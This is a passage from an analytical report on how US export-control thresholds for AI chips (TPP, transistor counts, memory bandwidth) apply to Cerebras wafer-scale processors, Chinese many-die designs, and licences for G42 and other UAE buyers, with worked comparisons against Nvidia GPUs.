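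The WSE-2 has 2.6 trillion transistors, or about 31 billion per rectangle. A chip with that many transistors would slightly exceed the 2026 limit but meet the 2027 limit of 35 billion, which would apply because the chip has no high-bandwidth memory. The foundry would need to count the transistors from the layout file, since multiplying area by process density would give about 50 billion, which is over both limits.

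Memory accounts for much of the transistor count. A standard SRAM cell uses six transistors to store one bit, so the WSE-3's 44 GB takes about 2.1 trillion transistors, more than half the total. About 625 MB of SRAM would use up a 30-billion-transistor limit before the designer added any arithmetic circuits. The limit therefore partly closes the gap for chips that use SRAM to avoid the DRAM bandwidth limits, at least when a Chinese company orders them from a foreign foundry.

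The presumption matters more for a slow wafer than for one as fast as the WSE-3, whose TPP already puts it in tier .a. A 16 nm wafer with a TPP of 4,000 would be in neither tier based on performance, because its performance density would be below 0.1. But it could have more than a trillion transistors, so a foundry making it for a Chinese designer would have to treat it as a tier .a chip.

A 28 nm wafer with planar transistors is outside the presumption, though a TPP of 4,800 would still put it in tier .a. According to The Straits Times, TSMC's guidance generally allows affected Chinese customers to use 28 and 40 nm processes only for chips without high-bandwidth memory or advanced packaging. That would rule out a system-on-wafer design, which depends on advanced packaging.

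### Why the count is for the whole package

If the limit applied to single dies, a customer could order dies with 25 billion transistors each, which would be below the limit when they left the foundry, and have a packaging company join four of them into a chip with 100 billion. The Bureau of Industry and Security described this risk when it explained the rule, saying that a customer could order a die just below the old 50-billion-transistor warning level and have another company build it into a product above the 3A090 thresholds.

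The rule applies the transistor count to the whole package, so the four dies' transistors are added together. In a system-on-wafer design, which also counts as one multichip circuit when its TPP is calculated, 40 such dies would have a trillion transistors in total. The rule requires an attestation from the company that does the packaging because a foundry that sells bare dies can count the transistors on each one but can't know how many dies will end up in the same package.

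Transistors are counted per package, so a buyer could put eight packages with 29 billion transistors each on one circuit board, and each package would be below the limit. The 3A090 performance thresholds have the same weakness.

### Large processors made in China

When a Chinese factory makes a chip for a Chinese buyer, there is no foreign exporter to apply for a licence. BIS claims authority over some foreign-made chips that are the product of US technology, but it can do little in practice to stop a sale inside China. The TPP of a Chinese wafer, whether 4,000 or 400,000, therefore has little effect on whether a Chinese company can use it.

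The Institute of Computing Technology at the Chinese Academy of Sciences has worked on a design called the Big Chip. RISC-V International's *China researchers report 256 core, chiplet-based processor* (2024) describes a version named Zhejiang, made on a 22 nm process, with 16 chiplets of 16 cores each, or 256 cores in total. The researchers wrote that the design could grow to 100 chiplets, or 1,600 cores.

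Zhang, in the South China Morning Post, presented the Big Chip as a possible way around US sanctions and described it as covering an entire wafer. But according to Tom's Hardware's *China planning 1,600-core chips that use an entire wafer*, the team had built the 256-core version and was still exploring a wafer-sized one.

These accounts give no speed for the chip, but a rough calculation suggests that it was not a competitor to Cerebras. If each core did four 64-bit multiply-accumulates per cycle at 1 GHz, all 1,600 cores would have a TPP of about 820, roughly half the lowest threshold in 3A090 and less than 1% of the WSE-2's TPP. The cores could be faster than this, but a chip with 1,600 general-purpose cores is a very different product from the WSE-2, which has 850,000 small cores built for AI.

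Huawei's commercial approach is to connect many separate packages. Its CloudMatrix 384 links 384 Ascend 910C processors. The Next Platform's *The Separate But Equal AI Realms Of China And The US* puts the system at more than 300 petaflops at 16 bits, compared with 180 for Nvidia's GB200 NVL72. Three hundred petaflops is about as much as 19 to 24 WSE-3s deliver at their CS-3 speed. Officially, SMIC, China's leading foundry, made the 910C on a 7 nm process, although there were rumours that TSMC had made some of the chips.

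### Can area make up for an older process?

A larger chip can compensate for an older process, which fits fewer transistors into each square millimetre. Cerebras's first-generation wafer is a rough example. It was the same size as the later ones but used a 16 nm process and had 400,000 cores. With four 16-bit multiply-accumulates per core per cycle and an assumed clock of 850 MHz, its TPP would be about 44,000, nearly three times that of an H100.

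The main drawback is power use. The computer built around that wafer used up to 20 kilowatts, while three H100s use about 4 kilowatts, based on the 1.3 kilowatts each implied by Kundu and colleagues' comparison. Matching one WSE-3 at its CS-3 speed would take five or six of the older wafers and 100 kilowatts or more, compared with 23 kilowatts for a CS-3.

Using several wafers also gives up some of the benefit of wafer-scale integration, because data must travel between wafers over much slower links. The first-generation wafer had 18 GB of on-chip memory, less than half as much as the WSE-3, so a large model would need more wafers even if arithmetic speed were not a problem.

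Yield, the share of manufactured chips that work, is a better argument for wafers. If an immature process left one fatal flaw per square centimetre, ten times the rate in the earlier example, only about one in 3,000 dies of eight square centimetres would be flawless. A Cerebras-style wafer would have around 460 flaws, but if each disabled a single core, the wafer would lose only about 0.1% of its 400,000 cores. This advantage applies only to flaws that the wiring can route around. A fault in the power supply, or a process error that affects a whole region, could still ruin the wafer.

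Building a processor from tested chiplets keeps out bad dies but adds the risk of assembly faults. If each of 100 chiplets had a 99% chance of being attached correctly, only 37% of processors would have no assembly faults. At 99.9%, the figure would be 90%. Spare chiplets and repairs could improve these results.

The Next Platform, discussing the Big Chip, argues that chiplets and wafer-scale processors differ mainly in how designers build the connections. Better connections don't raise total TPP, so designers compensate for an older process mostly by using more silicon and electricity.

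The Next Platform argues that China is trading power efficiency for scale, as it did with its largest supercomputers. This argument is convincing for total computing power if Chinese factories can make enough chips. The Next Platform questioned whether SMIC could make complex chips with reasonable yields on a 6 nm process without extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography, the most advanced method of printing circuits, but bet that it would.

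### Controls on tools, memory and software

The controls on manufacturing equipment are more relevant to Chinese-made wafers than the thresholds in 3A090. The Bureau of Industry and Security's control list, as revised in January 2025, covers EUV scanners and longer-wavelength scanners that can print features of 45 nm or less with very precise alignment. It also covers some machines that etch the vertical connections through silicon used to stack dies and build silicon carriers. A Chinese developer that joins many dies to avoid needing a finer process may therefore still need controlled tools.

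Additional restrictions apply to equipment and support for factories that make logic chips at 16 or 14 nm and below or with non-planar transistors. These restrictions don't cover a factory that makes only planar 22 nm chiplets, so older processes are easier to maintain and expand. The controls on particular machines still apply to such a factory.

The controls on high-bandwidth memory also affect many-die processors that depend on it, but not processors that use only SRAM. The software controls cover programs specially designed to develop or produce listed equipment, and BIS has clarified how its rules apply to the software keys that unlock some tools.

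A strategy based on area also needs a large supply of wafers. BIS controls add-ons that raise certain scanners' hourly wafer output by more than 1%. This restriction is particularly relevant to wafer-scale processors because each one uses a whole wafer.

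## Whether the measures track what a wafer-scale processor can do

TPP measures a chip's maximum theoretical arithmetic speed. It leaves out memory, which is where wafer-scale processors and GPUs (graphics processing units, the type of chip Nvidia sells for AI) differ most, so it is an awkward way to compare them.

### A WSE-3 against an H100

One WSE-3 is worth anything from half an H100 to several thousand, depending on the measure:

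| Measure | WSE-3 in a CS-3 | H100 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| TPP | 202,000 to 253,000 | about 16,000 | 13 to 16 |
| Advertised 16-bit speed (sparse) | 125 petaflops | about 2 petaflops | about 62 |
| Bandwidth of main memory | 21,000,000 GB/s | 3,350 GB/s | about 6,300 |
| Capacity of main memory | 44 GB | 80 GB | 0.55 |

The advertised ratio is four to five times the TPP ratio because Cerebras assumes many more zeros than Nvidia does. TPP is the better guide.

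TPP can still overstate the wafer's advantage, because it gives more weight to operations on longer numbers. Xie and colleagues write that most companies running AI models are moving to 4-bit arithmetic. They list Nvidia's B300 at 13.5 petaflops with 4-bit numbers, close to the 15.6 petaflops they give for a whole WSE-3 with 16-bit numbers. On these figures, the B300's TPP is 54,000 and the wafer's is 250,000. TPP therefore overstates the wafer's lead about fourfold for a customer who needs only 4-bit numbers. Nvidia's newer Rubin GPU, at 35 petaflops with 4-bit numbers, does more than twice as many operations per second as the wafer but has a lower TPP of 140,000. The distortion would be much smaller for a customer who needs 16-bit precision.

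### Speed for one user

Cerebras mainly sells speed in inference, which means running a finished model. The usual measure is the number of tokens per second that one user receives. Artificial Analysis, an independent benchmarking firm, tested two large models on Cerebras's service, as a press release from Cerebras and an article by VentureBeat (2026) report:

| Model | Date | Cerebras | GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|
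| Llama 4 Maverick (400 billion parameters) | May 2025 | 2,522 tokens/s | 1,038 tokens/s on eight Nvidia Blackwell GPUs |
| Kimi K2.6 (1 trillion parameters) | May 2026 | 981 tokens/s | about 146 tokens/s on the fastest GPU cloud |

The companies' own figures are harder to compare. Nakamura (2026) reports in *4,400 tokens a second will not fix your agent's last 18 boots* that Cerebras claims more than 4,400 tokens per second per user for the CS-4 on OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B. Nvidia reports 1,000 for its B200 on the same family of models. Cerebras (2026) advertises inference "up to 30x faster" than on GPUs, but such a multiple depends heavily on which GPU service is the baseline. In the Kimi test, Cerebras was 6.7 times as fast as the best GPU cloud and 23 times as fast as the median one.

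Er (2026), in *Accelerating GPT-5.6 Sol Ultrafast with OpenAI*, gives a Cerebras figure of up to 750 tokens per second for that model and calls it 11 times faster than Anthropic's Fable 5. The comparison is weak evidence about the hardware because the models differ.

None of these tests compares one wafer with one GPU. Even with 8-bit parameters, Llama 4 Maverick takes 400 GB, so Cerebras needed at least ten wafers to hold it in SRAM. Ten WSE-3s have a TPP of 2 million or more, while eight B200s have about 320,000. The wafers had at least six times the TPP and gave each user 2.4 times the speed, although both systems could serve other users at the same time.

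### Why fast memory helps

When a model writes a token for one user, the chip reads each parameter it needs from memory and uses it for one multiplication and one addition. A 16-bit parameter takes two bytes, so the chip does about one operation per byte read. An H100 could do around 300 operations in the time it takes to read a byte, so when serving a single user it spends nearly all its time waiting for memory and uses roughly 0.3% of its peak arithmetic performance. Xie and colleagues put the equivalent figure for a WSE-3 at 0.74 operations per byte, so its memory can supply parameters as fast as the chip can use them.

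GPUs make up for this by serving many users together. The chip reads each parameter once and uses it for all their requests, which raises total output but slows each user down. Xie and colleagues compare this to choosing between a bus and a Ferrari. Nvidia reports that the B200 can generate up to 60,000 tokens per second in total from one GPU, or 1,000 per second for one user.

*The Economics of AI Decoding Chips* (2026) states that token speed rises in proportion to bandwidth when memory is the bottleneck. On a wafer, other bottlenecks take over long before that. A hardware survey, *Large Language Model Inference Acceleration* (2024), reports that a research system called WaferLLM produced 2,700 tokens per second on a WSE-2 with Llama 3 8B, a model with 8 billion parameters. At 16 bits, the model takes up 16 GB. Some arithmetic puts the result in context:

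- An H100 can read 16 GB about 209 times per second, so it could give one user at most 209 tokens per second without tricks that produce several tokens per reading.
- A WSE-2 could in theory read 16 GB 1.25 million times per second, so WaferLLM reached about 0.2% of the limit set by bandwidth.

If the 2,700 figure is for a single user, the WSE-2 was at least 13 times as fast as an H100 could be. The WSE-2 has 7.5 times the H100's TPP and about 6,000 times its memory bandwidth. TPP understated the WSE-2's speed advantage in this case, but the TPP ratio was much closer to it than the bandwidth ratio was.

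*Efficient LLM Inference* (2025) helps explain the gap. It treats the time processors spend synchronising as a limit on speed per user, alongside bandwidth, arithmetic and memory capacity. It finds that hardware can easily pass 2,000 tokens per second for one user, but that reaching 10,000 would require smaller models, shorter inputs or better algorithms.

### Why small memory hurts

Llama 3 70B, which needs 140 GB at 16 bits, is too large for one WSE-3, so Cerebras splits it over four wafers. Each wafer holds some of the model's layers and passes only small intermediate results to the next. Feeding the parameters in from outside would be too slow, because 140 GB takes almost a second to cross the wafer's 150 GB/s connection and would have to cross it again for every token.

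Extra wafers add room for the model, but they don't make it faster for one user, because each token passes through the wafers one after another and each transfer between wafers adds a delay. Each active conversation also takes up SRAM on the wafers, since the model keeps a record of the text so far.

For DeepSeek V4, a 1.6-trillion-parameter model, Xie and colleagues compare 24 CS-3s with five racks of Nvidia's GB300, which they say would cost about the same. The wafers have about 1 TB of SRAM in total, and the racks have 100 TB of high-bandwidth memory. Xie and colleagues expect the wafers to be faster for each user and the GPUs to have much higher total output. At 72 GPUs per rack, the five racks have about four times the wafers' combined TPP. Ranking the two systems by TPP therefore matches their expected order for total output but not for speed per user.

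### Training

There appears to be no public, independent test comparing the training speed of a WSE-3 with that of H100s. Kundu and colleagues compare whole racks because they consider it unfair to compare a wafer with a single GPU, but they use peak figures. Even using Cerebras's figures for sparse computation, they find that B200 racks deliver about 1.5 to 3 times as much performance per watt and per dollar as Cerebras racks.

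TPP should in principle be a fairer measure for training. During training, a chip uses each parameter for many tokens at once, so arithmetic matters more and memory bandwidth less. This also makes it practical to feed parameters in from outside. A wafer takes about a second to load a 70-billion-parameter model, and at peak speed it can do the forward calculation for about 100,000 tokens in that time. Large training runs often process millions of tokens per step, so the slow connection need not leave the wafer idle. This calculation doesn't show how close a WSE-3 comes to its peak in practice, so the TPP ratio of 13 to 16 is best treated as an untested estimate for training.

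### Designing chips around the limits

Ning and Wentzlaff began their search for compliant chips by identifying which parts of a chip's design the rules constrain. Their best designs outperformed a restricted device by much more at generating output than at reading input, as expected from rules that limit arithmetic but place few limits on memory.

Researchers have recommended an "architecture-first" approach, in which regulators combine peak performance with limits on particular design features. Chips with the same peak can run a model at very different speeds. Adding design features to the measure made that spread up to 42.4 times narrower, so a regulator could predict a chip's real speed much more accurately. Regulators could also define a gaming chip by features that make it poor at AI, instead of relying on whether a company markets the chip for data centres. *Computer Architecture Under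 Economic Constraints* (2025), a thesis that makes the same recommendation, says the current rules seem to conflict with how engineers normally design chips.

The abstract of Ning and Wentzlaff's study does not mention wafer-sized chips, and the study's results provide little information about them. Making a WSE-3 comply would require cutting nearly all of its TPP, so a compliant wafer would be a very different product from a compliant GPU.

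### Workarounds and smuggling

Gupta and colleagues argued in 2024 that companies will keep finding ways around hardware thresholds. Their main example is Hunyuan-Large, a language model that the Chinese company Tencent trained on H20s, which were then legal to import. Tencent used a design that activates only part of the model for each token, 16-bit arithmetic, and software that splits a model over many chips. The H20's 96 GB of memory also helped. Another example is Nvidia's RTX 4090, a gaming card. It had a TPP of about 5,285, so Nvidia made a slower version, the RTX 4090D, for China.

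Hunyuan-Large is good evidence that chips below the thresholds could train a competitive model, but weaker evidence that the thresholds made no difference, because better software also helps companies with better chips. *Part III* of a report on verifying how companies use AI chips (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) makes this point about efficiency gains in general.

Aarne and Petrie view the thresholds more favourably. They write that the October 2023 definitions seem to have covered the relevant chips, and that widespread smuggling then replaced legal workarounds. If so, the definitions worked, and enforcement is now the weak point. Gupta and colleagues offer some support for this, since they also describe stockpiling, black-market purchases and remote rental of restricted chips.

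The H20 doesn't fit this account because it was a legal workaround for the 2023 limits. The Hudson Institute, a think tank, notes that the chip's memory bandwidth makes it useful for running AI at scale. The 2023 definitions seem to have limited the arithmetic speed of chips that could be exported legally, but not their memory speed. Neither account gives an example of a company adapting a wafer to the limits, which would be unattractive because of the lost speed.

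### Adding memory bandwidth

Del Sozzo and colleagues note that the thresholds ignore memory size and bandwidth, which both matter greatly for AI. The 2026 review policy for China, however, includes a DRAM bandwidth limit. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's *New BIS Licensing Policy for H200s* describes that limit and the TPP limit as proxies for a chip's ability to train advanced AI, though bandwidth is arguably a better guide to inference.

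Adding a DRAM limit to 3A090 would cover the H20 but not wafer-scale processors. Although AI Frontiers' *High-Bandwidth Memory* says every major AI chip maker uses high-bandwidth memory, a type of DRAM, the WSE-3 has none.

If the limit covered SRAM too, a WSE-3 would count as 6,300 H100s, far more than its measured speed justifies. The limit would also cover ordinary processors with large caches.

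Controlling whole wafers doesn't require a bandwidth limit. If Cerebras slowed a WSE-2 to a twenty-fifth of its normal clock speed, its TPP would fall to 4,800. WaferLLM, if it slowed in proportion, would produce about 108 tokens per second on Llama 3 8B, while an H20's memory bandwidth would allow up to 250 tokens per second. The slowed wafer would still have about 800,000 GB/s of memory bandwidth, 200 times the H20's, but a user would probably get faster answers from the H20.

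### Measuring delivered performance

Regulators could instead classify chips by how fast they run a set of standard models. This would avoid disputes about sparse speeds, clock speeds and spare cores. But the ranking would depend on what the test measured. A Cerebras system would do very well on speed per user and much less well on total output per dollar.

Measured results also change with software. Nvidia says that software improvements cut the B200's cost per token to a fifth in two months. Under a rule based on measured results, a chip could cross a threshold after the exporter had shipped it, and a manufacturer could stay below one by submitting poor software. TPP has neither problem, which is a strong argument for keeping a theoretical peak as the measure.

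Gupta and colleagues also propose regularly updated benchmarks. The US government would choose harmful uses of AI, train models for them on limited hardware and estimate what China could achieve. Officials could use the results to help decide where to set a threshold, but wouldn't use them to classify a chip.

Another option is to count the operations a chip performs after delivery. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, notes that H100s already contain suitable counters, but Nvidia built them for debugging, and an owner might be able to tamper with them through the chip's firmware. Ansari says secure metering needs research and cites an estimate of 18 months to four years for development, plus four more years for widespread use. A meter on a Cerebras wafer would also undercount the work, because the wafer's cores skip multiplications by zero and the meter would therefore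 log fewer operations than one on a GPU running the same model.

### Counting whole systems

If TPP were added up over a whole machine or data centre, 50 H20s and one WSE-2 would be treated alike. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, thinks the rules already require adding up the TPP of separately packaged chips on the same circuit board. That interpretation is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's legal sales of H20s for eight-chip servers.

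Two US rules have used totals for a whole cluster or data centre, and they give quite different results:

| Total | WSE-3s at CS-3 speed | H100s |
|---|---|---|
| 12 million TPP (remote-access rule, 2026) | 47 to 59 | 750 |
| 10²⁰ operations per second (Executive Order 14110, 2023) | 6,300 to 7,900 | about 100,000 |

The executive order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, required reports on clusters that exceeded this speed and had fast networking. It counted operations without weighting them by bit length. About 7,400 B300s would reach its total with 4-bit arithmetic, so one B300 counts roughly as much as one WSE-3, whereas under TPP the wafer counts about four times as much. At Cerebras's advertised speed, 800 wafers would reach the order's total. A cluster limit therefore needs the same detailed definitions as a chip limit, including whether to use dense figures.

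Cluster limits would also be harder for exporters to apply. A company selling one server can calculate the TPP of its chips, but it may not know what else the buyer owns or plans to buy. A buyer could get around the limit by ordering a large cluster in small batches from several sellers, just as a chipmaker could get around a per-chip limit without a density test by splitting a large chip into smaller ones.

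### Moving the thresholds

As technology improves, a fixed threshold covers a growing number of ordinary chips. Del Sozzo and colleagues find that the 16-bit speed of Nvidia's best data-centre GPUs grew by 68.7% a year from 2007 to 2025. If the 4,800 threshold had risen at that rate from October 2023, it would have reached about 25,000 by December 2026, not far above the 21,000 limit in the 2026 China policy.

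On the same schedule, a WSE-2 would drop below the threshold around the end of 2029, and a WSE-3 in a CS-3 between late 2030 and mid-2031. A wafer could then leave the controls while still generating text much faster than many GPUs. Adding a bandwidth limit that included SRAM would instead control wafers for too long. Memory bandwidth grew by only 29.6% a year, so a limit that started at 6,500 GB/s and rose at that rate would take about 31 years to reach the WSE-3's bandwidth.

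An older chip also remains just as capable when newer ones appear. Aarne and Petrie argue that governing the frontier as it moves is probably enough, since those with the most computing power can use it to defend against weaker systems. They still want officials to monitor and renegotiate thresholds, tightening them if systems below the limits prove more dangerous than expected.

Tightening the controls gives buyers a reason to stockpile before the new rules take effect. Plans for the 2024 memory controls leaked almost six months before they took effect, according to the Institute for Progress (IFP), and Gupta and colleagues report that Chinese companies stockpile whenever they expect new restrictions. A published schedule that only raised the thresholds would avoid stockpiling, but it would commit the government to releasing particular chips years in advance, before anyone knew what those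 chips could do by the release date.

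## Licensing Cerebras systems for G42 in the United Arab Emirates

The wafer in a CS-2, CS-3 or CS-4 scores far above the 4,800 threshold, so Cerebras can't avoid the licence requirement by adjusting the chip. Whether it can export a system depends on the system's destination and user. Since 2023, most of Cerebras's revenue has come from two customers in Abu Dhabi: G42, a group of AI companies, and Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence (MBZUAI), a research university.

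### The CS-2 licence

G42's relationship with Cerebras began before the United States had any controls aimed at AI chips. In November 2021, a G42 affiliate paid $40 million for 1% of Cerebras, according to Semafor's *G42’s US compute 4x higher than in the UAE* (2024). G42 later became Cerebras's main customer, providing 83% of its revenue in 2023 and 87% in the first half of 2024.

The October 2022 chip rule applied only to China, so it didn't require a licence for a CS-2 going to Abu Dhabi. But officials in Washington feared that American technology would reach China through G42, either as hardware or as computing time. The group had worked with the Chinese equipment maker Huawei and had invested in Chinese technology companies. In January 2024 Mike Gallagher, who chaired the House of Representatives committee on China, asked the Commerce Department to consider export restrictions on the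 group. G42 sold its Chinese investments and said it was removing Chinese hardware from its data centres.

By then, Cerebras needed a licence for a different reason. The October 2023 extension of the chip controls to group D:4 applied to any buyer in the United Arab Emirates, whether or not it had ties to China. Such ties could still affect whether BIS granted a licence and on what conditions.

Constellation Research's *Cerebras Systems preps IPO*, a summary of the company's 2024 filing for a share sale, notes that Cerebras had a BIS licence to sell CS-2 systems in the UAE. However, Cerebras also stated that year that it had installed, or would install, in the United States every system it had sold to G42. Cerebras therefore had permission to export the CS-2, but G42 was using it in the United States. The CS-2 was also ageing, since Cerebras launched the CS-3 in 2024 and later stopped making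 the older system.

Export licensing is separate from the US government's review of G42's stake in Cerebras. Cerebras said it had resolved the review in March 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *Chipmaker Cerebras Says US Signs Off on UAE Tie Ahead of IPO* (2025).

### Using US machines from Abu Dhabi

A customer can train a model on a supercomputer remotely. An engineer in Abu Dhabi logs in to a data centre in California, uploads the training text and the program, runs the job on the wafers there, and downloads the finished model as a file of parameters. For a 70-billion-parameter model, the 140 GB file takes about two minutes to download over a 10-gigabit connection. Running a model remotely transfers much less data, because only the questions and answers cross the network.

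In a draft of its share-sale filing, Cerebras (2024) said customers could buy a supercomputer for their own site or rent time on one through the cloud. G42 bought systems but kept them in American data centres, as part of a network called Condor Galaxy. It trained its Arabic language model, Jais, in the United States.

In October 2024 a G42 executive, Talal Al Kaissi, told Semafor that the group had 21 exaflops of computing power in California, Texas and Minnesota, and five in the UAE. The American figure probably relies on Cerebras's sparse ratings. Cerebras advertised the first Condor Galaxy supercomputer, which had 64 CS-2s, at four exaflops (4,000 petaflops), or 62.5 petaflops per machine. Without sparsity, the 21 exaflops falls to between 2.1 and 2.6. If the five exaflops in the UAE came from Nvidia chips at the same precision, their dense speed would be at least 2.5 exaflops. G42 may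 therefore have had about the same dense computing power in each country, although Al Kaissi's figures suggest a fourfold difference.

This arrangement needs no export licence because the hardware stays in the United States. The abandoned AI Diffusion Rule would have controlled exports of some advanced models, including the parameter files that a customer downloads after training.

The Remote Access Security Act, which the House passed in January 2026, would allow BIS to require a licence when a foreign person uses controlled American hardware over a network. Cerebras still listed the bill among the developments it was monitoring in its May 2026 prospectus, and the bill does not appear to have become law since. Even if it did, G42 would not automatically lose access to Condor Galaxy, because BIS would first have to write a rule covering that kind of use.

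Cerebras was also watching a rule that BIS proposed in January 2024. It would require American cloud providers to verify the identities of their foreign customers. Some providers would also have to report when a foreign customer trains a large model that could help with cyberattacks.

The remote-access rule that BIS adopted in November 2026 doesn't affect Condor Galaxy, because it covers only data centres abroad. It could affect a Cerebras data centre in Abu Dhabi that had more than roughly 50 CS-3s and served Chinese companies.

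This matters for G42 because it also sells computing to others. Its cloud company, Core42, offers Cerebras inference through a service called Compass. Cerebras and Core42 announced that customers worldwide could use Compass to run OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B at 3,000 tokens per second. They did not specify where the machines were, although the location determines whether Cerebras needed permission to install them.

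Keeping a wafer in California makes it much harder to steal or resell to a Chinese company, but does little to control what a remote user trains on it. A buyer that the US government distrusts could therefore use a US machine, without a licence, for work that would require one if the machine were in Abu Dhabi.

### Licences for the CS-3 and CS-4

In its 2026 prospectus, Cerebras stated that it had obtained licences to export "our CS-2, CS-3, and future CS-4 systems" to both G42 and MBZUAI. The licence it disclosed in 2024 was for the CS-2, so it probably obtained the others between that filing and May 2026.

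A licence covers particular products and recipients, so permission to export a CS-2 does not extend to a CS-3. BIS approved the CS-4 at least three months before it went on sale in August 2026. A CS-4 has three wafers running at twice the speed of the one in a CS-3, so it has about six times the TPP. A licence for 100 machines would cover 20 to 25 million TPP if they were CS-3s and 120 to 150 million if they were CS-4s. Cerebras has not disclosed how many systems its licences allow.

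The licences require Cerebras and its customers to meet what the company calls "rigorous security and compliance obligations" intended to prevent diversion and abuse. If they break the conditions, BIS can revoke a licence even after Cerebras has built the machines for the order. Cerebras could also face fines or criminal penalties, or lose its right to export.

There appears to be no public confirmation that Cerebras has shipped a CS-3 or CS-4 to the UAE. Semafor's *US chipmaker and key Abu Dhabi AI partner plots UAE expansion* (2025) reports that Cerebras was aiming for 40 megawatts of computing power in Abu Dhabi. The company hoped to put hardware in the UAE-US AI Campus, a data-centre complex planned to reach five gigawatts. It had 18 employees in the country in October 2025 and wanted 50 by the following year, mostly for systems and hardware work.

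Forty megawatts could power about 1,700 CS-3s at 23 kilowatts each, or fewer after allowing for cooling and other equipment. But the 40 megawatts was a target, and a hiring plan doesn't show that any machines arrived.

Revenue doesn't settle the question either. G42 and MBZUAI together accounted for 86% of Cerebras's revenue in 2025, or about $439 million. Cerebras could have earned that money from machines in the United States, as it had in earlier years, or from services. Cerebras also warns in the prospectus that war in the Middle East could put local infrastructure and operations at risk. That might refer to Cerebras hardware in the region, but it could equally refer to the customers' buildings or the company's local staff.

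### How many CS-3s equal 35,000 GB300s?

A licence can limit total computing power as well as the type of chip. In November 2025 the Commerce Department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* announced approvals for G42 and Humain, a Saudi AI company. Each could buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300s, subject to security and reporting requirements.

The word "equivalent" suggests that G42 could use at least part of the allowance for other chips. The department did not publish a method for converting them. Because TPP is the main measure in the chip rules, it is the obvious one to try, with these assumptions:

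- A GB300 counts as one GPU with a TPP of about 56,000, the earlier figure for Nvidia's B300.
- A CS-3 has a TPP of between 202,000 and 253,000.
- G42 spends the whole allowance on CS-3s.

The calculation is then:

- 35,000 × 56,000 = 1.96 billion TPP
- 1.96 billion ÷ 253,000 = about 7,700 CS-3s
- 1.96 billion ÷ 202,000 = about 9,700 CS-3s

The first assumption is the least certain, because Nvidia also uses the name GB300 for a module that combines two of these GPUs with a CPU. If the department meant 35,000 modules, the answer would double to between 15,500 and 19,400 CS-3s. The department called the GB300s "chips", so the lower figures are more likely.

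Another measure could produce a very different allowance:

| Basis of comparison | One GB300 GPU | One CS-3 | CS-3s equal to 35,000 GB300s |
|---|---|---|---|
| TPP | about 56,000 | 202,000 to 253,000 | 7,700 to 9,700 |
| Dense 16-bit speed | about 2.5 petaflops | 12.6 to 15.8 petaflops | 5,500 to 6,900 |
| Advertised 16-bit speed (sparse) | about 5 petaflops | 125 petaflops | 1,400 |
| Bandwidth of main memory | 8,000 GB/s | 21,000,000 GB/s | 13 |
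| Capacity of main memory | 288 GB | 44 GB | 229,000 |

Nobody would propose 13 or 229,000, but the choice among the first three rows could affect a negotiation. An official who used the figures in Cerebras's advertising would allow G42 only about a sixth as many machines as one who used TPP.

A licence application must state the total TPP of the chips in each item, so BIS already has the information it needs to convert by TPP. If Cerebras applied to export 1,000 CS-3s, the reviewer could calculate their total TPP as 202 to 253 million and compare it with the 1.96 billion for the GB300s. It is not public whether BIS does this, or whether exports under Cerebras's own licences count towards G42's 35,000.

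Measured by TPP, the approval is large compared with anything Cerebras has announced for the UAE. Forty megawatts could power about 1,700 CS-3s, which would use about a fifth of the approved TPP. G42's 21 exaflops in the United States in 2024 would use about 2%, if all of it came from Cerebras systems.

G42's approval in November 2025, for one company, was also about two and a half times the limit that BIS had planned earlier that year for the whole UAE and later abandoned. In October 2024 the Biden administration was already considering caps on chip exports to particular countries, including the UAE. The AI Diffusion Rule then gave most countries outside the closest US allies, including the UAE, a general limit of 790 million TPP each for 2025 to 2027. By TPP, that would have allowed the UAE either 3,100 to 3,900 CS-3s or about 49,000 H100s over the three years.

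A cap on total TPP removes much of the advantage of dividing silicon into smaller chips. Some advantage remained under the country caps because they counted only chips in tier .a. If Cerebras could have sold the silicon of a WSE-2 as 84 separate chips, none of them would have counted against the UAE's allowance.

### The July 2026 rule

On 10 July 2026 BIS removed the licence requirement on chips and computers in both tiers for some major buyers in the UAE: government agencies, G42, Core42 and eight American companies. The rule in the Federal Register requires every end user and the ultimate consignee (the party that finally receives the goods) to be on the approved list.

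| Recipient in the UAE | Licence needed for a CS-3 or CS-4? |
|---|---|
| Government agencies, including the armed forces | No |
| G42 (including G42 Cloud Technology) and Core42 | No, until 6 April 2027 |
| Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle, xAI and their subsidiaries | No |
| State-owned corporations | Yes, unless BIS approves them individually |
| MGX, an Emirati investment company | Yes, but BIS intends to review applications favourably |
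| Cerebras, for a data centre of its own | Yes, unless BIS approves it |

Cerebras is not on the list, but two of its largest new customers, OpenAI and Amazon, are. OpenAI has agreed to deploy 750 megawatts of Cerebras computing, and Amazon plans to put Cerebras systems in its own data centres. If either company wanted some of those systems in the UAE, Cerebras could ship them there without a licence.

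The exemption does not limit TPP, either per chip or across all of G42's purchases. The rule contains no reference to the 35,000 GB300 equivalents that the Commerce Department approved for G42 in 2025. Separate agreements with G42 or the Emirati government may still include limits and security conditions.

Approval does not override licence requirements that depend on how the chips will be used or who will use them. G42 could not, for example, rely on its approval to buy chips for a prohibited weapons programme. The November 2026 remote-access control also depends on who uses the chips, so it probably applies to G42's data centres too.

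The approval of G42 and Core42 expires automatically on 6 April 2027 unless BIS issues a further notice. In its explanation of the rule, BIS wrote that the two firms must "become U.S. companies" by that date or apply to keep their approval, but it did not define the phrase. Incorporating in Delaware might be enough, or G42 might have to move its headquarters or change its ownership. Under the chip rules, a company's nationality usually depends on where it and its ultimate parent have their headquarters. By that standard, an American subsidiary of an Emirati parent would not count as American.

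If the companies don't make the change, they can ask BIS for an advisory opinion. The Secretary of Commerce has 30 days to decide, after consulting the Secretary of State and the national security adviser, and BIS has another five days to notify the applicant. To be sure of an answer by 6 April 2027, G42 would have to apply by about 2 March. Even if G42 became a US company, it might still need a notice from BIS, because the expiry clause has no automatic exception for a company that meets the condition.

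Without a new approval, the licence requirement would return. Cerebras could rely on its existing licences for G42, provided they were still valid and had enough unused quantity. G42 could keep the machines it had already received, because the requirement applies only to exports, reexports and transfers, but it would need permission to transfer them to another company in the UAE that was not on the list.

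As of early December 2026, there appeared to be no announcement that BIS had extended the approval or that either company had become American.

### Where MBZUAI stands

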